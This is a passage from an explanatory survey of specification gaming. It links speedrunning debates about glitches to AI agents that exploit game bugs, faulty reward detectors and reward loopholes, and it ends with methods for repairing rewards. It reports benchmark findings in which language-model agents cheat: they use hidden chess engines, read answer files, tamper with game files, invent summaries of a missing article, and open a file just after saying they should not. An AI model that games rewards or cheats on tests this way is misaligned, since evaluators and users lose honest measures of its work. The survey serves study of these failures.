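This raises a problem with cheat codes, because they are part of the code too. Runners may not use a secret phone number in Grand Theft Auto IV that restores the player's health, but they may use a glitch in Ocarina of Time that makes Link practically invincible. Both make the game much easier. Hemmingsen concludes that speedrunners value subverting the designer's intentions most, then shared knowledge of the game, then skill. Using the phone number isn't subversive, because the programmers meant players to use it.

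By this standard the Road Runner agent did nothing wrong, since it used only the ordinary controls and used death in a way the designers had not planned. An evaluator testing whether an agent can do what the designer intended will conclude the opposite. Hemmingsen's account describes speedrunning well, but an evaluator can't simply adopt its values.

### Why "glitchless" is hard to define

Ocarina of Time speedrunners admit in their rules for glitchless runs that they cannot say exactly what a glitch is. They vote on techniques and publish lists of what they allow and ban. In *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* (2021), Ricksand looks for a principle that could replace these votes.

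Ricksand starts from a video maker's definitions. A glitch is a mechanic that the designers did not intend, while an exploit is an intended mechanic that leads to an unintended result. By these definitions, deathwarping is an exploit, because the designers intended Link to come back to life at a set place after dying, but did not intend players to travel this way. AI researchers use the word "exploit" for both glitches and exploits.

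The philosophy of sport offers three principles, and Ricksand finds fault with each:

- Formalists define a game entirely by its rules. If the code is the rulebook, then everything the code permits is legal, including glitches and cheat codes.
- Conventionalists accept whatever the players agree on. This describes what communities do, but gives them no reason to prefer one agreement to another, and a run could be a record one year and invalid the next.
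- Interpretivists look for the best interpretation of a game's purpose. This excludes cheat codes, but it would also exclude deathwarping, since players are obviously supposed to avoid dying.

Ricksand proposes allowing a technique in a glitchless run if it does not contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. Link may let an exploding bomb throw him across a gap, because bombs push people in his world. He may also visit places in the wrong order, because that breaks no law of nature there, but he may not walk through a solid wall.

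The test is easy to apply to bombs and walls but harder to apply to the Road Runner agent, because it is unclear whether a bird in the game's cartoon world comes back to life after it dies. Extra lives are a convention of video games and may not be part of the story. Ricksand concedes that the test can't settle every case and doesn't work for abstract games, which have no fictional world.

Groß and colleagues add that some technical glitches leave no trace in the fictional world, and that what is true in a story depends partly on its audience. They conclude that Ricksand's test is as arbitrary as a vote. This conclusion seems too harsh, because the test at least gives people reasons to argue about. But a published list of glitches is easier to apply, and two people who read it will usually reach the same decision.

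Ricksand also distinguishes strategic fouls, like the one by Suits's hockey player, from cheating, in which a player tries to avoid detection. This comparison may be more useful to evaluators. Deathwarping resembles a strategic foul, because the game registers the death and imposes its usual consequences. In another Zelda game, The Wind Waker, Link can run out of health and pick up a healing item before the game registers that he has died. Ricksand calls this clearly cheating.

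The Road Runner agent's exploit resembles a strategic foul, since the agent lost a life each time and still gained overall. An evaluator who finds such an exploit should examine the size of the penalty. If the program instead failed to register what happened, the evaluator should examine the program's detection first.

### Playing to win

The game designer David Sirlin argues in *Playing to Win* that people who want to become champions should use every legal advantage, though he accepts that most people have other priorities. *Playing to Win Overview*, his summary of the book, describes players whom competitors call scrubs. Scrubs may practise for years, but they hold themselves back with rules they made up, and they call an opponent's effective moves "cheap". Sirlin replies, "The game only knows winning and losing," as quoted in *Playing To Win*, a page about the book on the AI Alignment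 Forum.

By this reasoning, dying on purpose in Road Runner is good play if points decide the winner, and anyone who complains is applying a rule they made up. The argument applies even better to an agent than to a person, because an agent trained only on reward has no sense of honour to overcome.

But Sirlin writes about contests that both sides have agreed to and want to win. A researcher who wants an agent to progress through the levels has not agreed that only points matter. If the agent stays on level 1, Sirlin's argument implies that the researcher can't reasonably accuse it of cheating, but the researcher can still decide that the score was the wrong thing to reward.

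### Whether an exploit is a failure or a skill

Speedrunners give good reasons to count the use of exploits as skill. The Super Mario World run demands exact control, and finding the route took a deep understanding of the game. On this view, someone who dismisses the run because it skips the levels is judging it by the wrong achievement.

Krakovna and colleagues make a related point about agents when they call specification gaming the flip side of ingenuity. The same kind of search can lead to AlphaGo's surprising move or to the flipped block, depending on how well researchers specified the task. Making the search less thorough to prevent exploits would probably prevent good surprises as well.

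Human runners search in a similar way. A runner who tries everything to move faster in *Ocarina of Time* will discover that Link runs faster backwards, which is harmless, and may also discover how to pass through a door.

The argument for calling an exploit a failure is that it can demonstrate a different skill from the one the game is meant to test. The 41-second run is almost no evidence of whether the player could complete the levels of Super Mario World. Hemmingsen accepts that such glitches undermine the game's tests of skill.

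Backus (2025) interviewed six experienced players for *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* and found that they objected to exploiting bugs mainly when it spoiled the game for someone else. The sample is tiny and made up of Backus's acquaintances and their friends, but earlier research also found that many players see cheating as something one does to another person.

An agent playing an Atari game alone has no opponent to harm, but its score may appear in a table beside other agents' scores, and readers may use it to choose between agents. An undisclosed exploit can mislead them in the same way that a spliced video misleads readers of a speedrunning leaderboard.

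In speedrunning, the category determines whether an exploit counts as success. A glitch that wins an any% race would invalidate a glitchless run, although it takes the same skill in both. Runners avoid most disputes by choosing the category before they start. An evaluator can do the same by deciding in advance whether glitches count and publishing that decision with the score.

### Predicting exploits from glitch archives

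*The Speedrunning museum of accidents* (Scully-Blaker, 2018) describes speedrunning as a museum in which players collect and exhibit programming accidents in games. Players' videos, forums and tutorials explain how to reproduce each glitch. Some runners choose old versions of a game, so the collection includes glitches that the developers have since removed.

Before training an agent on a well-known game, an evaluator can use this material to predict what might go wrong:

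1. **Match the version.** A glitch may work on one console or release and not on another, so the entry has to apply to the software that the agent will use.
2. **Read the bans.** A glitchless rulebook often lists forbidden techniques, and a category named after a missing glitch points to one that changed the game completely.
3. **Work out what each glitch would earn.** Unlimited coins are useless in an any% run but very valuable to an agent that earns reward for coins. A trick that skips a level may cost an agent all the points in that level.
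4. **Check whether the agent could do it.** An agent that chooses an action every fourth frame can't press different buttons on consecutive frames. Sticky actions also disrupt tricks that need exact timing. Tool-assisted runs show what is possible without these limits.
5. **Look for impossible results during training.** Examples are a race time of zero, credits without a completed level, or a character inside a wall.

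Some glitches are much easier for an agent to find than others. An agent that learns by trial and error could slip through a wall by accident and be rewarded soon afterwards. It is very unlikely to stumble on the Super Mario World trick, which needs a long, exact sequence of actions and earns nothing until the end. Even people who know what they are looking for can take a long time. Runners of The Wind Waker suspected for years that they could get past a barrier before someone did it by accident, and reproducing the feat took more years.

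Language models may already know about a glitch from their training data. Fujinuma and colleagues included obscure open-source games in their benchmark partly because the routes and records of famous games are likely to be in that data. They compared ten models on Pokémon and on Tuxemon, a little-known game of the same type, and found almost no correlation between the two rankings (−0.18, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse). With only ten models this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support assuming that a model that does well in a famous game will do well in an unfamiliar one.

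For a game without an archive, an evaluator can start from the types of fault that Forward and colleagues found. The evaluator can test what happens if a player triggers an event in mid-air, as in the Koopa race, or fills the screen with objects to reach the limit on them. Slopes, corners and the edges of a level are also worth checking.

Speedrunners' archives are a limited guide to the glitches agents will exploit, because speedrunners want to save time. They have little reason to study a glitch that produces points slowly but without end, though an agent might learn to use exactly that kind. Speedrunners also know the game's intended goal and can explain which part of the game a trick skips. An agent that learns from reward gets no information about which walls were meant to be solid, and its score isn't labeled with a category.

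The archives are also incomplete. Forward and colleagues describe the wiki's list as a snapshot of the glitches people knew about and thought worth recording. Fujinuma and colleagues mention that a speedrunner found a new glitch in Super Mario Bros. about 40 years after its release, even though few games have been searched for faults by so many people for so long. In a new or obscure game, a short list of known glitches may only mean that few people have looked.

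## Exploits that use faults in the code or the reward detector

Speedrunners usually know when they are using a glitch, but an agent that learns from reward cannot distinguish glitches from intended play. If using a fault increases the agent's reward, training makes the agent more likely to use it.

The fault may lie in the game's code, in the simulator that runs a researcher's task, or in the reward detector. A researcher investigating a suspicious score needs to know which, because the detector can correctly count points that a bug in the game produced, or wrongly report success when the game is working properly.

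### A million points in Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing each cube's colour by landing on it, and completes the level when all the cubes have changed. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents to play this and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method that compares whole games instead of rewarding single actions. A program makes 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network, has each copy play one game, moves the network towards the 50 copies with the highest scores, and repeats the process from the improved network.

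One agent completed the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not move on to the second level, the cubes began to blink, and the score climbed to almost 1 million before time ran out.

The same agent got a low score in 22 of its 30 test games, which differed only in a short random delay at the start. The exploit evidently needs particular conditions, and sticky actions would probably disrupt it. The agent averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Agents from the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137, so a reader who saw only the averages might conclude that the best agent played almost 16 times as well as the next. When the standard deviation is larger than the average, it is worth checking whether a few games supplied most of the points.

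Another Q*bert agent found an exploit that needed no software fault. It waited at the edge of the pyramid until an enemy was beside it and then jumped off. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points for an extra life. As in Road Runner, the agent gained more by dying than it lost, and it repeated the move.

### Hide-and-seek

Researchers at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned reward for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them, and the hiders got a head start. Dharna and colleagues describe how the agents repeatedly found ways around the intended game.

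In early versions of the hide-and-seek game, the play area had no boundary. The hiders picked up a section of wall and kept running away indefinitely, holding it so that the seekers could not see them. The researchers enclosed the play area and added a penalty for leaving it.

For a while the agents then played as the researchers had hoped. Hiders blocked doorways with boxes and locked them in place, and seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. But both teams also discovered faults in the physics:

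- Hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, which forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.
- Seekers moved a box to a locked ramp, jumped on top of the box and surfed across the floor to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground.

The rewards fitted the intended goal throughout, since hiders did hide and seekers did find them. But the researchers had left out limits that human players would take for granted. Closing off the endless floor removed one exploit, but each team still had a reason to look for others because they were competing.

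The endless floor is a borderline case, because the simulator worked as its programmers had planned and no rule required the hiders to stay nearby. The ramp is a clearer fault, because solid objects are not supposed to pass through walls.

### StarCraft agents that let another program fight

In the first experiments without a shaping reward, agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge learned to leave the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI took over outside that area and played fairly well, so handing it the units was an easy way to win. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and the team thought training was going well. The researchers noticed the exploit only when they watched the battles.

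The victories were real, so checking the results of battles could not have revealed that the score was measuring another program's skill. An evaluator can catch this kind of exploit early by logging which program issues each command.

### Playing a dream of Doom

Some researchers train agents inside neural networks that have learned to imitate a game, because this can take less computation than running the game itself. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent this way on the shooting game Doom, in a 2018 experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount. To imitate the game, one network compressed each picture into a short code and another predicted the next code. The agent had to survive monsters that threw fireballs.

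The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters in the network's imitation of Doom from shooting. It could also move in ways that made fireballs disappear as they formed. Neither happens in the real Doom. The agent had reached situations unlike any in the network's training data, where the network's predictions were wrong. A policy that relies on wrong predictions will usually fail in the real game.

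This kind of fault is easy to expose because a researcher can run the trained agent in the real game and compare the two scores.

### Eating a hallucinogen to find the Oracle

A standard research task in NetHack gives the agent a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon, and nothing for anything else. The agent must survive a long descent before it earns any reward, and earlier methods had made no real progress without human demonstrations.

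Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, added a second reward based on a language model's opinions. They showed Llama 2, a language model from Meta, pairs of messages that NetHack displays during play, such as "The door opens.", and asked which looked more like progress. They then trained a smaller network to give each message a number r, so that

probability of preferring message A to message B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

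A difference of 1 between the two numbers corresponds to a 73 percent chance of preferring A. The agent earned reward only for messages in the top half. The researchers divided this reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in that playthrough, so a message's second appearance earned an eighth as much as its first. Without this reduction, agents got stuck in endless loops of trying to use armour and weapons that their controls did not let them use.

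With both rewards, the agent succeeded in about 30 percent of playthroughs according to the 2023 paper, and in 40 percent according to Dharna and colleagues. But when the researchers looked at how it played, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned a different routine:

1. Survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appears, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
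2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse. The agent's character starts to hallucinate, and monsters appear as other creatures chosen at random.
3. Find another monster and avoid attacking it, even if it attacks first.
4. Wait until the monster looks like the Oracle.

The reward detector checked whether a character near the agent looked like the Oracle, so it reported success when hallucination made another character look like the Oracle. NetHack worked correctly, since hallucination is supposed to mislead the player about what is there, but the detector relied on the same misleading picture.

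Klissarov and colleagues also built a version in which finding the Oracle counts only if the agent is not hallucinating. Their method succeeded less often without the exploit, but it could still lead an agent to the real Oracle.

### Minecraft items that nobody made

In Minecraft, players gather materials and craft them into tools. OpenAI trained an agent to play it using the same keyboard, mouse and screen as a person. The agent first learned to imitate people from a large collection of online videos. The videos didn't record which keys the players pressed, so a separate network guessed them, after learning from a small set of recordings that did. OpenAI then trained the agent further with rewards for obtaining items on the way to a goal such as a diamond.

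Dharna and colleagues describe the exploit the agent found. If a player selects an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory too soon, the item can appear in the inventory without being crafted. The player spends no materials and can't use the item. The game does not record a crafting event, but the reward detector checked the inventory instead, so it gave the reward anyway.

The agent collected the reward for a crafting table without having one. A player needs a crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe, and a pickaxe to mine better materials, so the agent got stuck near the beginning. The researchers thought this was the main reason training failed. They could have avoided the exploit by basing the reward on the game's record of crafting events, which was correct.

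An agent that had also learned from videos of the first few minutes of play avoided this trap. People almost always make a crafting table and simple tools properly in those minutes, and the agent had probably learned these steps well enough to go on to more valuable items. An agent that can do this would lose out by making a phantom table, because it would miss every later reward that depends on a real one.

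### A reward model that watched the score display

Reward detectors can also be neural networks that learn from examples. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict from Atari screens whether the player had just scored. They then blurred one part of the screen at a time and measured how much the prediction changed.

The most important part of the screen was usually the ball in Breakout, and it was the score display in Seaquest. The Seaquest network takes the last four frames as input, so it can detect that the display has changed without identifying the digits or using any information about the submarines. The Breakout network couldn't use this shortcut because the display in that game updates one step after the reward.

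When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout network's predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became much noisier. They also trained agents with and without the display. The table shows each agent's average true score.

| Game and screen | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout with the display | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout without it | 259 | 90 |
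| Seaquest with the display | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest without it | 934 | 540 |

Removing the score display lowered the Seaquest score by 24 percent for the agent with the learned reward and by 47 percent for the agent with the true reward. The true reward could not have become less accurate, so the drop is poor evidence that the noisy predictions did any harm. No agent in this experiment exploited the display, since changing it in normal play requires scoring a point. The network that predicts the reward would be vulnerable in a game with a glitch that alters the displayed score.

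A simpler task shows how such a fault can stay hidden. An agent had to reach a goal square in a small grid, and it covered the square, hiding it from view, when it got there. The learned reward network gave a high reward whenever no goal was visible. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this by drawing artificial screens with the goal erased. The network gave a reward of almost 1, even though the agent had not reached a goal. Agents trained on this reward still performed almost perfectly, including in a version with two goals. But they would fail if the grid contained an object that destroyed the goals when touched, because the network would reward them for touching it.

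### Comparison with speedrunners' glitches

Several of these exploits resemble faults that Forward and colleagues found in Mario games. Only the programmers could confirm the matches, and the Q*bert match is especially uncertain because the cause of that exploit is unknown.

| Exploit | Closest type of fault | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Endless points in Q*bert | Leaving one state before the next is ready | The first level ends but the second does not begin |
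| Hiders running away forever | Badly defined boundaries | The floor had no edge |
| A ramp pushed through a wall | A correction that creates a new error | The simulator probably tried to separate overlapping objects and moved the ramp the wrong way |
| Surfing on a box | A missing check | The simulator did not check whether the agent was touching the ground |
| StarCraft handover | Badly defined boundaries | Crossing a line passed control to another program |
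| NetHack hallucination | Two different objects treated alike | The detector took a disguised monster for the Oracle |
| Phantom crafting in Minecraft | Leaving one state before the next is ready | The player closes the inventory before the game has finished setting up the recipe |

The imitation of Doom and the Seaquest reward model are both neural networks, so their faults don't come from a single line of code where a programmer forgot a check. An evaluator has to find these faults by testing the networks on unusual inputs, as Michaud and colleagues did with artificial screens.

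### Whether more capable agents exploit more

A more capable agent can reach more of a game, including its faults. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic study of the problem. According to *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), it found across four domains that stronger optimisation could increase the measured reward while making agents worse at the intended task.

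The NetHack exploit fits this pattern. An agent trained only on the Oracle reward never discovered it. Klissarov and colleagues explain that the agent learned new abilities from the language model's preferences and could then use them to exploit the detector. It had to survive for thousands of turns to reach the yellow mold, which the less capable agent could not do. The researchers call this misalignment by composition, because each reward led to acceptable behaviour on its own and the exploit appeared only when they combined the two.

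Agents completed the Oracle task much more consistently with the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, than with the versions of 13 billion or 7 billion. Most of these successes were probably hallucinations, so the better language model seems to have produced more exploitation.

But ability did not determine which route the agent took. When the researchers reworded their instructions to Llama 2 while keeping nearly the same meaning, the resulting agent went down the dungeon and found the real Oracle. In Minecraft, a better grasp of the basics even kept an agent away from the exploit. A more capable agent can reach both the exploit and the intended solution, and its choice then depends on which it finds first and which gives more reward.

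In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested language models for specification gaming in eight settings. None of the settings is a game, but each has a scoring rule that a model can satisfy in an unintended way. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and the grading program checks only that every answer has the right format. A model games the specification if it invents a summary of the missing article without saying that the article is missing.

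They compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. In every pair, the trained model exploited its task more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. On average, exploitation quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43 percent in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the untrained models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything.

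Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models in the comparison exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. Each model also had at least one setting where more reasoning led to less exploitation.

Ability alone does not explain the large differences in how often current models cheat. *CheatBench* measures how often agents cheat when a task makes clear that they should do their own work but gives them a way to avoid it. In its board games, an agent plays chess or Go against another model from a favourable position. A file contains instructions for reaching a game engine, a program that finds strong moves, and using it counts as cheating. Another category includes counting jigsaw pieces and a contest to work out where a photograph was taken, with the answer stored in a nearby file. The table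 shows how often eight of the nine agents tried to cheat, as a percentage of attempts, and their average over all ten categories.

| Agent | Board games | Photographs and jigsaws | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50 | 57 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 70 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 90 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 34 | 93 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82 | 100 | 72 |
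| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93 | 100 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 100 | 100 | 78 |

GPT-6 Astra, which scored close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3, cheated much less in board games than several other models. However, Phan and colleagues report that earlier models such as GPT-5 cheated less on matched tasks, even when they found the opportunity. Cheating may therefore be increasing over time while models of the same generation still differ widely, presumably because their developers train them differently.

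A low rate of cheating in one kind of game is weak evidence of a low rate in another. Claude Fable 5.1 almost never used the chess or Go engine but cheated in 70 percent of attempts with photographs and jigsaws.

### Whether knowing the goal prevents exploits

The agents that played Q*bert and hide-and-seek had no information about what their designers wanted. A language model is trained on text about games and can often infer the goal, or a researcher can state it in the instructions, so one might expect the model to avoid exploits.

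Players in NetHack start with a pet, and the scoring rules give them a reason to kill it, partly because the pet kills monsters that would otherwise earn them points. An agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99 percent of playthroughs. An agent trained only on a language model's preferences did so in 33 percent, and still achieved a higher score. The model's preferences apparently reflected, to some extent, the common human view that people shouldn't kill their pets.

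Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, including the miniature boat race. They also used a garden where the agent should water tomatoes but can reach a spot that makes every tomato look watered. The visible reward counts tomatoes that look watered, and the hidden measure counts tomatoes that are actually watered. The models saw only the grid, their own position and the available actions, and were not told the goal or the reward. The table shows averages for playthroughs of up to 50 moves.

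| Model | Boat race: visible reward | Boat race: hidden measure | Tomatoes: visible reward | Tomatoes: hidden measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

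Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model, worked out the race from the picture and sailed almost perfect laps. Its sister model did much better when told to complete laps. Without that instruction, it lost about 20 points of visible reward. Çağatan and Zhao call this behaviour a clear exploit, but an exploit should gain reward, so the model more likely did not know what to do. GPT-5-mini did fall into the familiar loop of stepping onto an arrow and back, but it scored well below the 25 points that either a perfect loop or perfect laps would earn.

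The tomato results look more like exploitation, since three of the four models collected two to four times as much visible reward as their watering earned. But a model that does not know it should water tomatoes cannot be deliberately ignoring that goal. In another environment, the reasoning model scored well on a measure of whether an agent accepts being switched off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile that switches it off for something to collect.

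Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models on the visible reward. The versions with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters both settled into the two-square loop, earning about 22 points of visible reward and almost nothing on the hidden measure. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not prevent exploits in a related task. The researchers attribute the failure to models finding the exploit before the intended route. This cannot fully explain the boat race result, because laps earn no more visible reward than the loop.

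### The effect of instructions

One word in the instructions can change what a model proposes to do. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) gave three reasoning models a written description of a noughts and crosses game that they were about to lose, because the opponent had two ways to complete a line and they could block only one. The description also mentioned the files that ran the game. Each model stated what it would do next, and Malmqvist counted how often it proposed altering those files instead of making a move.

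| Instruction | o1 | o3-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aim to win | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Do anything to succeed | 28% | 62% | 36% |
| An "evil" player who aims to win | 11% | 75% | 48% |
| Always find a creative way to win, even when it looks hopeless | 63% | 80% | 81% |
| Never consider a move that would lead to losing | 3% | 0% | 0% |

With the last instruction, the models quit the game in 51 to 66 percent of cases, which is a reasonable way to avoid a losing move. Asking for creativity raised the average rate of tampering to 75 percent, although the figure in the paper's text is 77.3 percent.

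It is debatable whether those proposals were exploits. Someone who asks for a creative way to win a hopeless game may seem to invite the player to break the rules, since no legal move could win. The models also described an action only in an imaginary game. They date from 2024 and early 2025. The experiment mainly shows how much a measured rate of exploitation depends on the wording of the task.

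Phan and colleagues found the same sensitivity in models that could act. Their chess task builds on one by Valentine, whose prompt asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which might suggest that outside help was acceptable. When Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to demonstrate their chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply.

Adding "Don't cheat!" or asking for the agent's own work could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work.

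More specific instructions can work better. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting, the overall exploitation rate fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Exploitation dropped almost to zero in a sales task but fell much less in coding tasks where one of the tests was wrong. When the researchers told models to skip any task they could not complete, Grok 4 still invented the missing summary in 7 percent of attempts, and every other model did so in less than 3 percent. However, researchers can forbid a particular exploit only if they have already thought of it, and nobody had anticipated the one involving the yellow mold.

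Some models break a rule that they have just stated. In one *CheatBench* task outside games, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein and found out where a colleague's designs were stored. It wrote that it should not look at them because that would misrepresent its abilities, but opened the file in its next action.

Agents that cheat often seem to recognise the conflict between passing a test and following the specification. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examines 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated on a test. In 454 of them (97 percent), two language models acting as judges agreed that the agent had recognised this conflict in its reasoning. After a hint that an auditor might check the work, two of the tested models reasoned about detection much more often, but neither cheated less.

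These agents knew what the user wanted and still pursued the test result. But the 97 percent figure covers only episodes that ended in cheating, so it doesn't show how often an agent noticed the same conflict and then did honest work. A researcher would need to count those cases too before concluding that knowing the goal makes no difference.

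## Repairing a scoring rule and checking the repair

Researchers who fix one exploit often find another. In hide-and-seek, a boundary stopped the hiders from running away forever, but both teams went on to exploit the game's physics. Researchers therefore need to test the repair in a way that does not depend on the reward, and repeat the test after every change.

### The procedure

1. **Watch complete episodes.** Pick some at random as well as the best and the worst. A rising reward looks the same whether or not the agent is exploiting something.
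2. **Measure the intended goal separately.** In a boat race, record laps and finishing times, and keep these numbers out of the reward.
3. **Locate the fault.** It may lie in what the rule rewards, in the game's code, or in the reward detector.
4. **Change the reward or the environment.** Make the smallest change that removes the exploit, so that its effect is easy to see.
5. **Retrain from the beginning.** An agent that has already learned the exploit may never try anything else.
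6. **Look for the next exploit.** Train for longer than before, use several random starting points, and return to step 1.

For the third step, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest comparing the reward for an episode that contains the bad behaviour with the reward for a version that leaves it out and changes as little else as possible. If the bad version earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. If it earns less, the agent may just have learned badly.

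In the miniature boat race, laps and the two-move loop earn the same reward, because the rule gives 3 points for entering a tile clockwise but deducts nothing when the boat reverses out. Suppose a researcher deducts 3 points for leaving a tile anticlockwise. Each two-move loop then scores 3 − 3 − 2 = −2 points, or −100 over 100 moves, while laps still earn 50.

The researcher could instead change the environment by making the tiles one-way. This would make the exploit impossible, whereas the deduction only stops it from gaining points. Blocking an exploit is usually safer, but it changes the game, so earlier scores and human records may no longer be comparable. In NetHack, where agents camped on the early levels to kill monsters, removing the monsters would destroy most of the game, so changing the reward makes more sense.

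Identifying what is wrong with a reward helps in repairing it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt distinguished three kinds of error, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists as misweighting, ontological and scope errors. A misweighted reward counts the right things in the wrong proportions, so a researcher can fix it by adjusting the weights. An ontological error means counting the wrong thing, such as tomatoes that look watered rather than tomatoes that are, and changing the weights won't help. A scope error means measuring the right thing in too small a part of the game, such as counting collisions only on the first lap.

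### Bonuses that cancel

Many loops begin with a bonus that a researcher added to help the agent learn. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

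Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general solution in 1999, known as potential-based shaping. The researcher chooses a function Φ, the potential, which rates how promising each state of the game is. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the normal reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back.

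*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the proof, illustrates the difference with a row of four squares leading to a goal. Moving into the goal earns 100 points, and every other move loses 1 point. An ordinary bonus adds 3 points for each step right between squares. The potential-based version gives the squares potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and the goal a potential of 9, so a step right between squares adds 3 points and a step left subtracts 3. The table gives total points without discounting (γ = 1) for an agent that starts on the first square. A detour is one step right and one step back.

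| Route | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| 10 detours, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| 100 detours, then the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

Each detour adds a net 1 point under the ordinary bonus, so the agent scores higher the longer it delays reaching the goal. Under the potential-based bonus, each detour lowers the score by 2 points, as it does without a bonus. Scores in the last column are always 9 points higher than those in the first, so both columns rank the routes in the same order.

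The same cancellation works with discounting. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

All the states in between cancel out. In an endless game, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving only a term that depends on where the agent started.

If a researcher leaves the factor γ out of the bonus, an agent can earn points by moving back and forth. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent steps from a potential of 0 to a potential of 3 and back. The correct bonuses are 2.97 and then −3, which is discounted to −2.97, so they cancel. Without γ in the bonus, they are 3 and −3, the second is still discounted to −2.97, and the round trip earns 0.03 points.

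Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding such a bonus leaves the best policies unchanged. In any given state, the bonus lowers the long-run value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Their theorem has several conditions:

- The game has a finite number of states and actions.
- The potential depends only on the state, and the bonus uses the same discount factor as the agent.
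- If γ = 1, the game has a final state with no further rewards, and every policy eventually reaches it.

The potential should also be the same, usually zero, in every state where an episode can end. Otherwise an agent could get extra reward by ending the episode in a state with high potential.

The theorem does not require the potential to be accurate. A terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same (Brown University course slides, 2024). The ideal potential is the total future reward that the best policy would collect from each state, which a researcher can often estimate. For example, if every move loses 1 point and succeeds about 80 percent of the time, a square ten moves from the goal should have a potential of about −10 / 0.8 = −12.5.

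Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that reward is faulty. It would have stopped the bicycle's circling, which the added bonus caused. But it would not have moved the CoastRunners boat out of its lagoon, because the game's own points made staying there the best policy. In the miniature boat race, a completed lap returns the boat to its starting square, so the bonuses over the lap cancel just as they do over a two-move loop.

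### When a useful step replaces the goal

Researchers sometimes skip the subtraction and reward an agent for being in a promising state. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse how this can go wrong. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else.

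The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it earns nothing and which is hard to leave. From there it can reach an instrumental state, where it loses 1 point per step. It can stay in that state or move to the terminal state, where it earns a large prize before returning to the common state.

Suppose the prize is 100 points and an attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1 time in 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average. Now suppose the researcher rewards the instrumental state with 5 points because it leads to the prize.

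| Policy | True reward per step | Reward per step with the 5-point bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going for the prize | 0.97 | 1.03 |
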